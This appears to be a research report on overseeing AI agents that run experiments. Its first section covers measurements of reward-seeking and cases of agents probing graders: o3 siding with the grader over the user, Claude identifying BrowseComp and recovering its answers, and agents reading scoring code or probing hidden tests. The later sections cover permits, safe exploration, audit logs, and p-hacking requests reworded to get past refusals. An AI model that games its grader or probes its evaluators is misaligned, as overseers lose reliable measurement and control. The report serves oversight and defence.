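An agent would gain from studying its grader only if it would act on what it learned. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) measure this directly in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*. They define reward-seeking as the degree to which a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader rewards.

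They trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents in which its grader wants one thing and OpenAI's leadership wants the opposite. A second copy received documents with the preferences swapped. Let R be how often a copy shows some behaviour f, with G for the grader and D for the developer. The measure is

Δ = logit R(G wants f, D wants the opposite) − logit R(G wants the opposite, D wants f),

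where logit(x) = log(x / (1 − x)). A positive Δ means that the model sides with the grader. The documents have to cover both parties, because a model that learns only what the grader wants may assume that users want the same. Højmark and colleagues put the claims in training documents instead of the prompt because a model may treat a conflict stated in a prompt as a test. GPT-5.5 did this, and sided with the user.

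They applied the method to versions of OpenAI's o3 from a training run that focused on capabilities and had no safety training. In one task, the model had to break a promise to be honest in order to finish its work. A late version broke the promise 87% of the time when the documents described a grader that rewards finishing, and 9% of the time when they described one that rewards honesty. For an early version, the figures were 40% and 24%. Δ therefore rose from about 0.75 in the early version to 4.2 in the late one. Both sets of documents reduced promise-breaking in the early version, probably because they made honesty more prominent, so the gap is more informative than either rate alone.

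As training went on, the models also sided with the grader more often when the choice was only about coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. This trend is an average over 14 tests, and its strength varied between them. Choices between other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, changed little.

Reinforcement learning may not always have this effect. In *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after this kind of training, and did not find it. This was one course project on a different model, so it doesn't overturn the o3 result.

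*Physics of RL* hypothesises that more varied training may make reward-seeking more likely, based on a toy model in which enough variety lets reward-seeking dominate even if it starts out very rare. Suppose a trainer has 1,000 episodes. A habit that helps in only one environment has about 100 chances to earn reward if the episodes are spread over 10 environments, but only two if they are spread over 500. A habit of working out what the grader will reward can earn reward in all 1,000 episodes either way.

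Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* similarly argues that training may reinforce widely applicable patterns of thought in more circumstances. Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), by van der Weij and colleagues, presents a mathematical framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait more common, which could help to test such arguments. If such arguments are right, training on varied tasks may reinforce reward-seeking, but an agent that runs experiments needs that variety to cope with unfamiliar tasks. Narrowing the range of tasks would probably be a mistake, but the trainer should measure reward-seeking as the range grows.

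Neither line of work shows that agents will experiment to find out what a grader rewards. Højmark and colleagues gave the model a belief about this, so their main result shows what a model does once it has such a belief. The argument about varied training applies to any strategy that works in many settings, and guessing what a grader rewards from the wording of a task may work in about as many settings as experimenting does. The o3 result does show that information about the grader would have changed the late version's choices, which is necessary for that information to have value to the model.

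### Agents that went looking

In AISI's 2026 study *What can sandboxed AI agents learn about their evaluation environments?*, researchers put an open-source agent called OpenClaw in a sandbox and instructed it to find out how and why it was there. The agent concluded that it was in an evaluation, identified AISI, inferred the full name of the employee running it, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research. After each round, the researchers tried to hide the clues, but the agent repeatedly found other ways to get the same information.

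The agent was instructed to look, so this is evidence of ability, but not of whether an agent would look unasked. Still, a tester shouldn't rely on a sandbox to conceal who is running the test. Removing every detail may not help either, since an unusually empty environment can also suggest a test.

While Anthropic was testing Claude Opus 4.6 on BrowseComp, a set of 1,266 questions that require long web searches, the model tried to identify the test without being told to. *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) reports that the model began to suspect its question came from a test, which The Decoder attributes to the question's unusual structure. The model checked 122 of the 165 public questions in one benchmark, found no match, and moved on to other benchmarks. It eventually identified BrowseComp and recovered the answers.

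This was systematic and uninstructed, but rare. Anthropic counted 11 questions that the model answered from leaked benchmark material, and only two involved this kind of reasoning. In the other nine, the model came across the answers in public sources such as papers and blog posts. When Anthropic blocked the leaks and reran the 11 questions, the model still got 8 right, and its overall score fell only from 86.81% to 86.57%.

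Other agents have searched for their graders and read them. Højmark and colleagues report that early and late versions of o3 both did so in up to a third of samples on tests designed to reveal reward-seeking. In one example, which they chose for its clarity, the user asked for an odd number, but the model could see information describing a grader that rewarded even ones. The model disregarded the user and aimed to satisfy the grader.

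Some of the agents that Slocum and colleagues tested also read the scoring code without being asked and changed their behaviour to suit it. These agents concluded that they would score higher by asking other agents for help, which was the misbehaviour the test was designed to detect. The researchers had to exclude these runs from their results. Evaluation awareness made the agents look worse in this case, so a tester who expects it only to make agents look better than they are would misread such behaviour.

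The case closest to a covert experiment comes from METR (2026), which found that GPT-5.6 Sol had used some intermediate submissions to get information about hidden tests. Such submissions are experiments on the evaluator. METR detected a higher rate of cheating by this model than by any public model it had previously tested with the same software. That rate covers every kind of cheating, so it doesn't show how common the probing was.

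None of these studies shows an agent, without instructions, varying its own behaviour over a planned series of trials and comparing how its evaluator responds. Claude's search was systematic, but it involved reading public material. GPT-5.6 Sol and some agents in the Hugging Face incident did probe graders on their own initiative, so overseers should treat uninstructed probing as a real behaviour. There is no measurement of how often it happens, or of whether agents do it more as they get better at experimenting.

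### Innocent reasons to inspect an environment

Most agents that inspect their environment have ordinary reasons. A programmer reads test files to learn what the program should do, and an agent given a broken task will check its settings to see what is wrong. The table gives some possible explanations for the same actions.

| What the agent does | Ordinary reason | What would suggest a test of the evaluator |
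| --- | --- | --- |
| Reads the test files | They specify the required output | It goes on to look for what the tests fail to check |
| Searches for the wording of a question | It is looking for the answer | It drops the question and tries to identify the benchmark |
| Inspects permissions and network settings | A file or service is missing | It tries to find out who is monitoring it |
| Submits several versions | Each one corrects an error | The versions differ only in ways the task doesn't require |
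| Checks whether a system is real | It wants to avoid harming anyone | It takes less care once it decides that nobody is checking |

Any one sign is weak evidence if agents often inspect the grader for innocent reasons. Suppose 1 run in 100 includes an attempt to study the grader. The agent opens the scoring file in 90% of those runs, and in 20% of the others for ordinary reasons. Opening the file then raises the probability of an attempt from 1% to only about 4%. Suppose the agent also keeps examining the file after it has everything the task needs, and that this happens in 60% of runs with an attempt and 1% of runs without one. If the two signs are independent within each group of runs, seeing both raises the probability to 73%.

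Even continued probing can have other causes. Agents in the Hugging Face incident may have kept probing to raise their scores, but Slocum and colleagues also cite METR's suggestion that they had a general drive to explore or to serve the group. An agent that probes only out of a habit of exploring may still learn something that helps it avoid detection.

A tester with a copy of the agent can use the test of intent from the start of this report to distinguish some of these explanations. If the agent reads the scoring file only to learn the required format, it should stop when the tester puts the format in the instructions. If it still opens the file, the tester can change something in the file that affects the score but is unrelated to the task. An agent that changes its work to match is trying to satisfy the grader. The tester should repeat this over many runs, because an agent's choices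 vary by chance.

Disclosure helps less than one might expect, because an agent may report an action without understanding that it is objectionable. In one of Slocum and colleagues' runs, an agent wrote in its final report that it had taken the reference answer from Hugging Face, but called this cheating only when the researchers asked afterwards. Still, an agent that openly reports inspecting the grader gives the overseer a chance to object.

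A tester can decide what to do with an agent's score without knowing the agent's motive. NIST, the US standards agency, judges cheating in evaluations by whether the solution violated the evaluator's intent, regardless of whether the model knew or should have known that it did. If an agent finds a leaked answer, whether by accident or by searching for it, its score no longer measures its ability, and the tester should discard the score or rerun the test. Motive matters when separately deciding whether to trust the agent with live work, because an agent that searched for the answer is much more worrying than one that found it by accident.

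## Setting limits before the agent starts

When an agent opens a scoring file, an overseer often can't tell whether it is studying its evaluator or doing its job. So some safeguards must work regardless of the agent's motive. Authorization limits define which experiments an agent may run without further approval. People set these limits before the agent starts, and the agent can't change them.

### Six limits, in order

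The designer first chooses which variables the agent may change. A list of permitted variables is safer than a list of forbidden ones, because nobody can foresee everything an agent might try. For the online shop, the list might include the settings file on a spare server and the number of connections that the checkout program opens to the database. The agent's password should not work on anything else. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues point out in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems* that an agent that may send email can still persuade a person to do what the agent itself may not. The limits should also cover what the agent asks others to do.

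Each variable then needs a range, preferably of values the shop has already used without trouble. The next limit is on who the experiment may affect, such as only test accounts or only the customers of one server. If the agent will deliberately give different customers different versions, the consent rules in the section on experiments on people also apply.

The fourth limit is on the number and pace of experiments across all copies of the agent. Shavit and colleagues also suggest that agents "time out" at intervals until a person reauthorises them. The fifth limit should cover total spending, computing use and harm to customers. Limiting each experiment doesn't control the total, since twenty tests that interrupt 40 customers each will interrupt 800 altogether.

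An agent that is told its budget may still exceed it. *Rewards for Budget-Aware Multi-Turn Agents That Adapt to Arbitrary Test-Time Constraints* (2026) reports that two small models trained with stated budgets still overspent in a simple simulated world. When they overspent, they generally exceeded the tightest budgets by the largest percentage. *RSIGym* (2026), an environment for agents that do AI research, enforces the budget outside the agent. Each service checks the remaining balance with a separate authorization service before doing any work, and once the money runs out, even a training run in progress stops. A designer who copies this should reserve the cost of each experiment before it starts. Otherwise, ten experiments that start at the same time could each pass the check and overspend together.

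The last limit is the list of actions that need a person's approval. Shavit and colleagues recommend requiring approval for decisions where even a small chance of error is too risky, such as a large, irreversible payment. They add that actions people review only afterwards should be easier to reverse than those that need approval. The repair agent can therefore restore a setting without approval, but an engineer must approve a restart that cuts off paying customers.

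### Pricing harm and capping it

Within these limits the agent still has to choose, and the designer can build harm into that choice in two ways. One is to subtract a price for expected harm:

choose the experiment e with the highest EIG(e) − λ · E[harm(e)],

where λ is the price of one unit of harm. Kuaishou's agent scores its finished experiments in roughly this way. The other is to maximise information under a hard cap:

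choose the e with the highest EIG(e) such that harm(e) stays within c.

In the example with four possible causes, test A checked the settings file on a spare server and test B restarted the live checkout program. A third test, C, records every live order in full for ten minutes. It identifies the cause with certainty but slows the checkout, so some customers give up. The penalty in this example is 0.005 bits per interrupted customer, and the cap is 50 customers.

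| Test | Information | Forecast of customers interrupted | Score after the price | Within the cap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.971 bits | 0 | 0.971 | Yes |
| B | 1.000 bits | 200 | 0.000 | No |
| C | 1.846 bits | 40 | 1.646 | Yes |

Both methods choose test C. But suppose the forecast was based on a quiet hour, and test C will actually interrupt 400 customers. Its true score is then 1.846 − 2 = −0.154, far below test A's, and the number of interruptions is eight times the cap. Both methods fail here because they check only the forecast, not the actual harm.

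The methods react differently to smaller errors. With the penalty, test C beats test A as long as the forecast is below 175 customers, so forecasting 60 instead of 40 changes nothing. With the cap, the same error rules out test C and loses 0.875 bits. However, the penalty doesn't limit total harm, because an informative enough experiment can justify any amount of it. The cap does, but harm below the cap doesn't affect the agent's choice. For example, with a cap of 250 customers and only tests A and B available, the agent would interrupt 200 people for an extra 0.029 bits. It makes sense to use both, with the cap to rule out some experiments and the penalty to rank the rest.

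A cap on expected harm also allows experiments with a small chance of serious harm. An experiment with a 1% chance of interrupting 4,000 customers has an expected harm of 40 interrupted customers, which is within the cap of 50. The designer should instead limit the probability of interrupting more than 50 customers, for example to 0.5%. This experiment would exceed that limit.

The more experiments an agent searches through, the more likely it is to find one whose harm has been underestimated. Suppose the limit is 50 interrupted customers, and the agent considers 100 tests that would each interrupt 100, with forecasts that are typically off by 30 in either direction. If the errors are independent and follow a bell curve, there is a 99% chance that at least one forecast falls below 50. The agent will find that test and run it, although none of the 100 should pass. Agents that invent their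 own experiments can produce many candidates, which is a further reason for people to supply the harm forecasts. They should use the pessimistic end of the range and compare past forecasts with what happened. It is better still to have a program count interrupted customers during the test and stop it at 50, if the harm builds up gradually and the program can detect it.

### Expanding from settings known to be safe

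An agent that is adjusting a setting can learn in small steps which values cause harm. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) introduced a method for this called SafeOpt, the best-known form of safe Bayesian optimisation. One application in the paper was electrical stimulation for patients with spinal cord injuries, where a badly chosen pattern could cause pain.

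Suppose the repair agent is tuning the number of database connections on one server, and at least 95% of payments there must succeed. SafeOpt works as follows:

1. The designer supplies some starting settings known to be safe. Here there is one, the present 40 connections.
2. The agent fits a Gaussian process, a statistical model that estimates the success rate at every setting along with how uncertain each estimate is. This gives each setting x an interval with a lower bound ℓ(x).
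3. A new setting x′ becomes safe to try if some safe setting x satisfies ℓ(x) − L · |x − x′| ≥ h. Here h is the threshold and L is the most that the success rate can change per connection.
4. Among the safe settings, the agent considers those that might be the best and those that might reveal further safe settings. It tries the one with the widest interval, updates the model and repeats.

If the lower bound at 40 connections is 98% and L is half a percentage point, the agent may move up to (98 − 95) / 0.5 = 6 connections away, so it can try 46. If measurements at 46 raise the lower bound there to 97%, it can go on to 50.

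Sui and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every setting the agent tries stays above the threshold, and after enough trials the agent finds a setting close to the best one it can safely reach. The designer chooses δ, which limits the risk over the whole run, so a δ of 1% is much stricter than a 1% risk on every trial. The guarantee applies to the average success rate at each setting, so individual payments can still fail.

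SafeOpt can only find settings it can safely reach, so if 80 connections would work best but everything from 55 to 70 is unsafe, it will never get to 80. Sui and colleagues also assume that trying a setting doesn't change the system, so the method doesn't protect against deleting a table or any of the other traps discussed earlier.

The guarantee depends on smoothness, meaning that similar settings have similar effects. If the success rate near 40 actually falls by one point per connection, it may be only 92% at 46, and the agent breaks the threshold on its first step outwards. Software behaviour often changes more abruptly than this. A database with a maximum of 45 connections refuses the 46th, and no modest value of L describes so sudden a change. An engineer who knows about the maximum should put it in the permitted range instead of leaving the agent to discover it.

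A second assumption limits how complicated the whole curve can be by limiting a number called its norm. The norm and the confidence level determine how wide the intervals must be. In the original formula, the intervals extend √(2B + 300γ · log³(t/δ)) standard deviations in each direction, where B limits the norm, t is the number of trials and γ measures how much the trials can reveal. With B and γ at 1, ten trials and a δ of 1%, that is about 314 standard deviations, and the agent could hardly expand.

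Programmers have therefore used a rule of thumb instead of the formula. In *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025) report that, as far as they know, every earlier implementation did this, usually with two standard deviations. This discards the guarantee, and in their simulations the true curve sometimes left the interval. Tighter formulas exist, but they still need a limit on the norm, which engineers can't work out from what they normally know about a system. The fuller study behind their paper, *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), found that guessing too low a limit can easily lead to unsafe trials, while guessing too high can leave the agent stuck at its starting settings.

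Fiedler and colleagues propose dropping the norm. Their method, LoSBO, takes a measured value, then subtracts the largest possible measurement error and L times the distance. It uses the model's intervals only to guide the search, and no longer to determine what is safe. An engineer can at least discuss whether L is right, although *A Decade of Bayesian Optimization for Controller Tuning and Robot Learning* (2026) notes that finding a valid L is not trivial either.

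A mobile network is a closer match for the shop. *Causal Online Learning of Safe Regions in Cloud Radio Access Networks* (Hammar, Alpcan and Lupu, 2026) describes a method that doesn't need safe starting settings. It does need a map of which variables affect which, and the map in the paper has 220 variables and 367 links. The method first only observes the network, using the map to correct for confounders such as traffic, to find an initial safe region. It then makes small interventions to expand that region, waiting after each one long enough to see whether the network still meets its requirements. On a 5G test network, it needed up to ten times fewer samples than methods that ignore the map. A repair agent should also observe before it intervenes, but a live shop's map may be incomplete, and a missing link could make an unsafe setting look safe.

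### Handing the decision to a person

All of these methods use the agent's own uncertainty, which the agent can also use to decide when to ask an engineer. Suppose that asking costs £50, including orders lost during the wait, and that a harmful mistake costs £5,000. The agent should ask whenever it puts the chance of harm above 1%. But if it estimates 0.5% when the true chance is 5%, it will go ahead and lose £250 on average to save £50. The decision to ask should therefore not depend only on the agent's estimate. A separate program can require the agent to ask whenever nobody has run that type of experiment on the system before.

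The engineer can also run the experiment while the agent watches, as the mentor does for the Mentee agent that Cohen and colleagues proposed. Once an engineer has safely restarted the checkout several times under similar load, the designer can add such restarts to the permitted list.

Besides setting limits, people can help choose which ideas an agent pursues. *Edits Without Abilities* (2026) studies agents that try to improve a small vision-language model by editing its weights. Once an agent had found a plausible type of edit, it spent the rest of its budget refining and confirming it, and a larger budget rarely produced a new idea. The paper recommends that the agent propose two or three distinct approaches, with a quick estimate of the most each could achieve, and that a person pick one. It also recommends that a person run the final check on held-out data, so that the agent can't tune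 its work to that check.

### A chemistry agent with an approved campaign

In *Closing the Analyze-to-Design Gap*, Liu, Isbrandt and colleagues (2026) applied many of these limits in a laboratory. Their agent looked for the best way to make an azo compound, a type of dye, from a simpler chemical. It proposed a plate of 28 small wells, which chemists reviewed and prepared by hand. Twenty-four wells held six oxidants at four doses each, and four were controls. The agent then chose which well an instrument should analyse next. Each analysis, or injection, separates a sample into its components and weighs their molecules.

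Before the campaign, the agent drafted its limits and the researcher approved them on a single card. The card set the objective, the permitted wells, the measurement method, the injection volume and the number of injections. The agent could then act within those limits without further approval, as long as a separate switch was on. The researcher could turn the switch off at any time.

The agent never controls the instrument directly. Software on the laboratory's server first checks each request against the approved limits, the switch and the emergency stop. The record system then confirms the sample exists and creates an entry for the measurement. A third program, on the instrument's own computer, checks the method again, makes sure nobody else is using the machine, and only then starts the run. The agent can't approve a campaign, choose an unregistered well, exceed the budget, delete records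 or alter the log of its own actions. If a check fails, the agent gets an error message with the reason.

In the physical campaign, the agent made 465 tool calls, and the checks blocked or delayed 12 requests. The agent's longest stretch without a message from the researcher was 8 hours and 27 minutes, during which it submitted 13 wells and analysed 16 results. It correctly ranked potassium permanganate far above the other oxidants, and a separate analysis with the instrument maker's software gave the same result.

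The refusals are limited evidence of security. Eleven of them concerned duplicates, a busy instrument or a full queue. Only one stopped the agent from doing something it had no authority to do, when it tried to submit an injection before the researcher had turned on the switch. The agent then posted its request in the project's chat room. It never tried an unapproved method or went over budget, so the campaign shows that the checks work with a cooperative agent, but not how well they would work against one that was trying to get around them.

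People bypassed one of these limits. About 20 minutes after approving a limit of 20 injections, the researcher asked for every well to be measured and raised the limit to 30. The interface had no way to amend an approved campaign, so the new limit was written directly into the campaign's record, without going through the approval step. In the end the campaign used exactly 20 injections. Another 12 didn't count towards the limit, because 11 came before the approval and one was a blank run during method development. Such a limit is a poor guide to total use, so an operator should count everything from the agent's first action.

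The campaign covered every well, so it couldn't show whether the agent makes good choices when injections are scarce. Liu and colleagues therefore ran the agent, using the model Claude Opus 5, in 23 simulated campaigns. A simulated instrument returned the stored result for whichever well the agent chose.

| Injections allowed | Campaigns that identified the best well | Chance that random choice includes it |
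| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 or 2 | 0 of 6 | 4% or 7% |
| 4 | 2 of 3 | 14% |
| 8 or more | 14 of 14 | 29% or more |

The agent typically measured the best well at about its seventh injection, compared with an average of 14.5 for a random order. With 12 or more injections, it also recovered the full ranking of the oxidants. But in the single campaign with 28 injections, enough for every well, the agent worked through the plate in order and reached the best well only at injection 21. If this holds up in more runs, a budget affects how an agent searches as well as how much it can do.

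Random choice is a weak baseline, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge, and they didn't test a fixed schedule or Bayesian optimisation. Their light-absorbance readings suggest that a very simple rule would have done about as well. Permanganate gave by far the strongest result at every dose. Someone who tested one dose of each oxidant, then the other three doses of the strongest one, would have needed at most nine injections to find the best well, without any AI.

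The replays also all use the same plate, model and type of instrument. Nobody tried the emergency stop during the physical campaign, or tested whether a dangerous result would pause the work for human review. The checks control which actions reach the instrument but don't assess whether the chemistry is hazardous. That matters more once an agent can start new reactions, as it can in *La Agente Óptima* (Müller, Bai and colleagues, 2026). The flow-chemistry system in that paper won't start until a technician at the robot's own computer has certified which vials are where.

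### One file and five minutes

Autoresearch, a small program that the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy released in March 2026, has far simpler limits. Its agent tries to improve how a language model trains. Following the instructions in *autoresearch* (Karpathy, 2026), the agent edits one file, trains the model for five minutes and keeps the change if a single score improves. It repeats this about 100 times a night. Kahn (2026) reports in *‘The Karpathy Loop’* that in an early run the agent carried out 700 experiments in two days and found 20 improvements. Together, these made a somewhat larger model train 11% faster.

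The limits make the agent's work easy to review. A person can read every change in one file, and the fixed training time makes results comparable. But the published instructions don't describe any program that enforces the one-file rule. The file that calculates the score is marked "do not modify", and Karpathy advises users to "disable all permissions", apparently so that the agent can work overnight without stopping to ask. The rule also restricts only which file the agent edits. That file can contain any code, and Karpathy told critics that the agent has access to the internet.

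This may be acceptable on a spare machine with nothing valuable on it, where the worst likely outcome is a wasted night, but it would be reckless on a live shop. Stronger limits are possible even for research. *Auto Research with Specialist Agents Develops Effective and Non-Trivial Training Recipes* (2026) describes a similar system that measures every score outside the code the agents can edit and, in one task, audits edits for attempts to touch the scoring program. These measures stop an agent from just printing a better score. Each session also ends after a set number of tool calls.

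### What limits cost

Limits reduce what an agent can learn, and a limit that is too tight can waste the resources the agent does use. In the chemistry replays, campaigns with one or two injections never found the best well, and real campaigns of that size would have used up instrument time without answering the question. An operator should estimate how many experiments a question needs and run none if that is more than the operator can allow.

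Approvals use up people's attention. Shavit and colleagues warn that reviewers who must approve many actions quickly can become a "rubber stamp". Standing limits help by settling routine requests automatically, as group approval does for harmless tests on users.

An automatic monitor can help choose which of the remaining requests need a close look, but only if it rarely raises false alarms. In *Testing Language Model Agents Safely in the Wild*, Naihin, Atkinson and colleagues (2023) built a monitor from GPT-3.5, a model long since replaced. It caught 98.3% of the unsafe or off-task actions in their test, and 82.1% of its alarms were correct. They had set the share of bad actions in the test at 30%, so their figures imply that the monitor also flagged about 9% of harmless actions. If only one action in 1,000 were bad, it would raise about 93 false alarms for each real one, and a reviewer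 would soon stop looking closely. For at least half its alarms to be real at that rate, a monitor could flag no more than about 0.1% of harmless actions.

The hardest problem is a harmful experiment whose steps are each harmless on their own. An agent might have permission to read order histories, reword messages and choose when to send them. With these permissions, it could find out which wording gets customers in debt to spend more. A running total of costs wouldn't reveal this, because each step costs almost nothing. It helps to have a person approve the agent's questions as well as its actions. If the agent has to link every experiment to an approved question, a series of experiments that serves some other question becomes easier to notice.

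### A permit for the repair agent

The permit below is for an agent investigating failed orders at the online shop. Its numbers are examples, and an operator should replace them with figures from the shop's records.

| Term | Experiment permit |
| --- | --- |
| Question | Which of the four suspected causes, or what other cause, is making orders fail? |
| Responsible person | The engineer on duty, who can refuse, pause or end any experiment |
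| May read | Error logs, server measurements and release history, but no customer messages |
| May change | The settings file on the spare server; the number of database connections on live server 3 |
| Range | Any earlier version of the settings file; 34 to 46 connections |
| Who may bear the effects | Test accounts, and the 5% of customers on server 3 |
| Number and pace | 20 experiments across all copies of the agent; one live change at a time, then ten minutes of watching |
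| Total cost | 50 interrupted customers and £100 of computing, reserved before each experiment starts |
| Needs approval each time | Restarting a live program; recording live orders in full; contacting anyone outside the operations team |
| Never | Deleting data; assigning customers to different versions; testing alarms, monitors or graders; asking anyone else to do these things |
| Must ask first | If a result fits none of the suspected causes, or the agent can't tell whether a system is live |
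| Automatic stop | Payment success on server 3 falls three percentage points below the other servers, a cost limit runs out, or measurements stop arriving; the program then restores the last safe setting |
| Written before each experiment | The question it serves, the result the agent expects, and the operations team's forecast of harm |
| Enforcement | A separate program holds the passwords, checks every request and keeps a log that the agent can't edit |
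| End and changes | Expires after four hours; only the responsible person can extend or amend it, using the same approval form |

Under this permit, the agent can run test A immediately but needs approval for tests B and C. Any other request goes to the engineer, who can approve it only by amending the permit. The three-point stop and the range of connections come from the SafeOpt example and assume that the success rate changes by at most half a point per connection. If nobody can support that assumption with past records, the engineer should remove the live setting from the permit.

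The engineer should also test the permit before the agent starts. The engineer can use the agent's account to send one request of each forbidden type to a copy of the system, try to spend more than the budget, and press the stop button. If any request gets through, the agent shouldn't start until someone fixes the program that enforces the permit.

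## Auditing the experiments an agent has run

A permit limits which experiments an agent may run, but someone still has to check afterwards whether the agent kept to the approved question and drew a sound conclusion. The auditor needs a record of each experiment, and part of that record must be written before the result exists.

### What to write down, and when

Suppose the repair agent wants to know whether 44 database connections on server 3 would cause fewer failed payments than the present 40. The record might look like this:

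| Entry | When | Who or what writes it | Example |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Question | Before | The agent, with a person's approval | Do more connections reduce failed payments? |
| Hypotheses | Before | The agent | 70% likely that failures fall, 30% that they stay the same or rise |
| Measure | Before | The agent | Share of all payments that fail on server 3, compared with the other servers |
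| Stopping rule | Before | The responsible person | Two hours, or sooner if failures rise past the permit's limit |
| Decision rule | Before | The responsible person | Keep 44 only if failures clearly fall |
| Actions | During | The program that holds the passwords | Every request with its time, including refused ones |
| People affected | During | The order system | 900 payments |
| Outcome | After | Fixed code | 1.9% failed, against 2.0% elsewhere |
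| Decision | After | The responsible person | Return to 40 connections |

The entries written before the experiment remove choices the agent could otherwise make after seeing the data. Without a fixed measure, it could report only returning customers, only the second hour or only orders above £50, whichever made 44 connections look best. It could also end the test when the results happened to look good if there were no stopping rule. The stated probabilities also let the auditor check whether the agent changed its beliefs by the right amount.

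The record also has to include experiments that failed, crashed or were abandoned. An auditor who sees one successful test can't judge it without knowing whether it was the only test the agent ran or the best of twenty.

Scientists call writing the plan in advance preregistration, and it works less well when experiments are quick to run. *Mitigating LLM-based p-Hacking by Preregistering for the Next LLM*, a 2026 paper on research that uses language models, points out that researchers can run and revise an analysis on a released model as often as they like, so a plan they register later proves little. It proposes registering the plan for a model that nobody has released yet. A shop can get a similar effect by having the program that holds the passwords lock the plan before the agent can change a setting or see any results.

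An agent should write a full plan before it changes a live system or compares groups of people, or when somebody will base a decision on the result. An agent looking for a fault may read fifty logs, and an automatic entry for each is enough.

### Who keeps the record

Auditors can use two tools that Chan proposed in 2024, agent identifiers and activity logs. An agent identifier is a label on an agent's messages or requests that shows the recipient that an agent sent them, and sometimes which agent. An activity log records some or all of an agent's inputs and outputs. Both the company that runs the agent and the companies whose tools it uses can keep one.

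Separate logs are valuable because an auditor can compare them. If the shop recorded 40 test orders from an agent and the payment provider recorded 60, the auditor knows to look for the other 20. The auditor needs identifiers to match the records, especially when an agent starts other agents to do part of its work.

Some effects appear only after an agent has stopped running, so Chan argues that logs may have to outlast the agent. Privacy is a reason to keep fewer logs. In 2024 some providers already offered business customers a service without logging, and Google's version kept logs for only 72 hours, which is too short to reconstruct a month-long experiment. As a compromise, an auditor could start with totals, move on to records without names, and get identifiable records only for a compelling reason.

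Some operators now keep records of this kind. The chemistry agent in the previous section could not alter the log of its own actions. *An Auditable AI Agent Loop for Empirical Economics* (Shin, 2026) adapts Karpathy's autoresearch so that a researcher can trace everything the agent tried. As in the original, the agent may edit one script but not the file that calculates the score, and a log lists every attempt.

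Shin used this system to search for better ways of combining economic forecasts, running 661 experiments across three searches. On the data used in the searches, the three winning methods had errors 14%, 49% and 19% lower than a simple average of the forecasts. Shin then tested them on later data, which he assembled only after the searches ended. Two of the methods still had lower errors than the simple average, by 5% and 19%, but the third had errors 9% higher. With only 36 quarters of later data, none of these differences is statistically significant.

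The log also showed when each search drifted from its instructions, which the final scores alone would not have revealed. The instructions prohibited combining the method with others but encouraged radical ideas if progress stalled. All three searches ended up well beyond the original task.

In Shin's system, the agent writes the log itself. The system saves every version of the script, so a researcher can recompute any score that looks wrong. But an agent with full control of a folder could delete a saved version and its log entry, perhaps only to tidy up. An operator should send each entry immediately to storage that the agent's account can add to but not change. The auditor's notes and alarm settings should also be hidden from the agent, which could use them to learn which experiments go unnoticed.

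### Meta's A/B testing agent

*Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (Daley, Gorbachev and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that helps Meta employees interpret A/B tests. The agent fetches results, checks them and looks for the causes of anomalies, and people decide what to launch. Unlike the agents at YouTube and Kuaishou, it doesn't choose what to try on users.

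The language model chooses which procedures to run and in what order, and fixed code calculates every number. Suppose an employee wants a report every morning on how a test is doing. The agent first looks up which dates have data, then requests results for those dates. The tool rejects any date outside the test's lifetime and skips dates that the platform has excluded. The agent also has to retrieve the results of a data-integrity check. Finally, it submits the report to a template, which accepts it only if every section is complete and every table and figure links to the output of a calculation tool. If the template rejects the report, the agent has to fix it.

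Most of the engineering went into making results trustworthy. Of the agent's 97 skills, or written procedures, 52 help to establish or restore trust in a result, although users most often ask just to see the results (45% of requests). In an early version, the model wrote its own code to reach other services. This caused more errors, so the team replaced most of that code with commands that accept only certain inputs. The team also limited the agent's reading to documents that experts had checked, and its answers improved.

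The agent can still investigate freely, which is useful. It once found in ten minutes that a metric was being counted twice on days when test versions changed, a problem that would otherwise have stayed open for a day. But its answers got noticeably worse when the team connected it to a question-and-answer forum, where it had no template to fill in and no results to link to.

None of these controls prevents p-hacking, trying different analyses until one looks significant and then reporting it as if it had been planned. In several sessions, the agent recommended techniques such as removing days with unfavourable results. Employees sometimes got this kind of help by asking whether any seven-day period was significant, or whether there was a valid reason to remove an unfavourable date. Daley and colleagues cite work by Asher and colleagues in which rewording requests this way got round coding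 agents' refusals to p-hack.

A report on the best seven days would satisfy the template, because every number in it would be correct and linked to its source. The error would be in the choice of days, so Meta now audits completed sessions for searches across metrics or time periods, exclusions made after the results were in, and tests extended after someone saw how they were going. Employees may look at anything while debugging, but a launch decision should be based on the metrics, success criteria and duration set before the test began.

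Daley and colleagues don't report how many sessions involved p-hacking or how many cases the audit misses. The audit would probably miss an employee who searched for a significant result by hand and then asked the agent for one innocent-looking analysis, so an auditor also needs to compare the final report with the original plan.

### How repeated testing produces false results

Suppose a new checkout page has no effect, and the agent compares it with the old page on 20 independent measures. At the usual 5% threshold, each comparison has a 5% chance of a false positive. The chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%.

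Checking one measure 20 times as data come in does less damage, because each check includes most of the data from the previous one. The last column of the table comes from *Trial Sequential Analysis in systematic reviews with meta-analysis*.

| Number of tests | Chance of a false positive, independent tests | Chance of a false positive, repeated looks at one growing dataset |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
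| 2 | 10% | 8% |
| 5 | 23% | 14% |
| 20 | 64% | 25% |
| 100 | 99% | 37% |

Anyone who keeps checking a test indefinitely is certain to see a false positive eventually. A person who checks once a day might look 14 times in two weeks, while an agent that checks every five minutes looks about 4,000 times.

Medical researchers have long set a stricter threshold when they look at the data repeatedly during a trial. According to the James Lind Library's *Long overdue recognition of Klim McPherson's 1974 article on sequential analysis*, McPherson calculated that ten looks at the data raise a 5% error rate to nearly 20%, and that a threshold of 1.07% at each look brings it back to 5%. The stricter threshold works only if the researchers fix the number of looks in advance.

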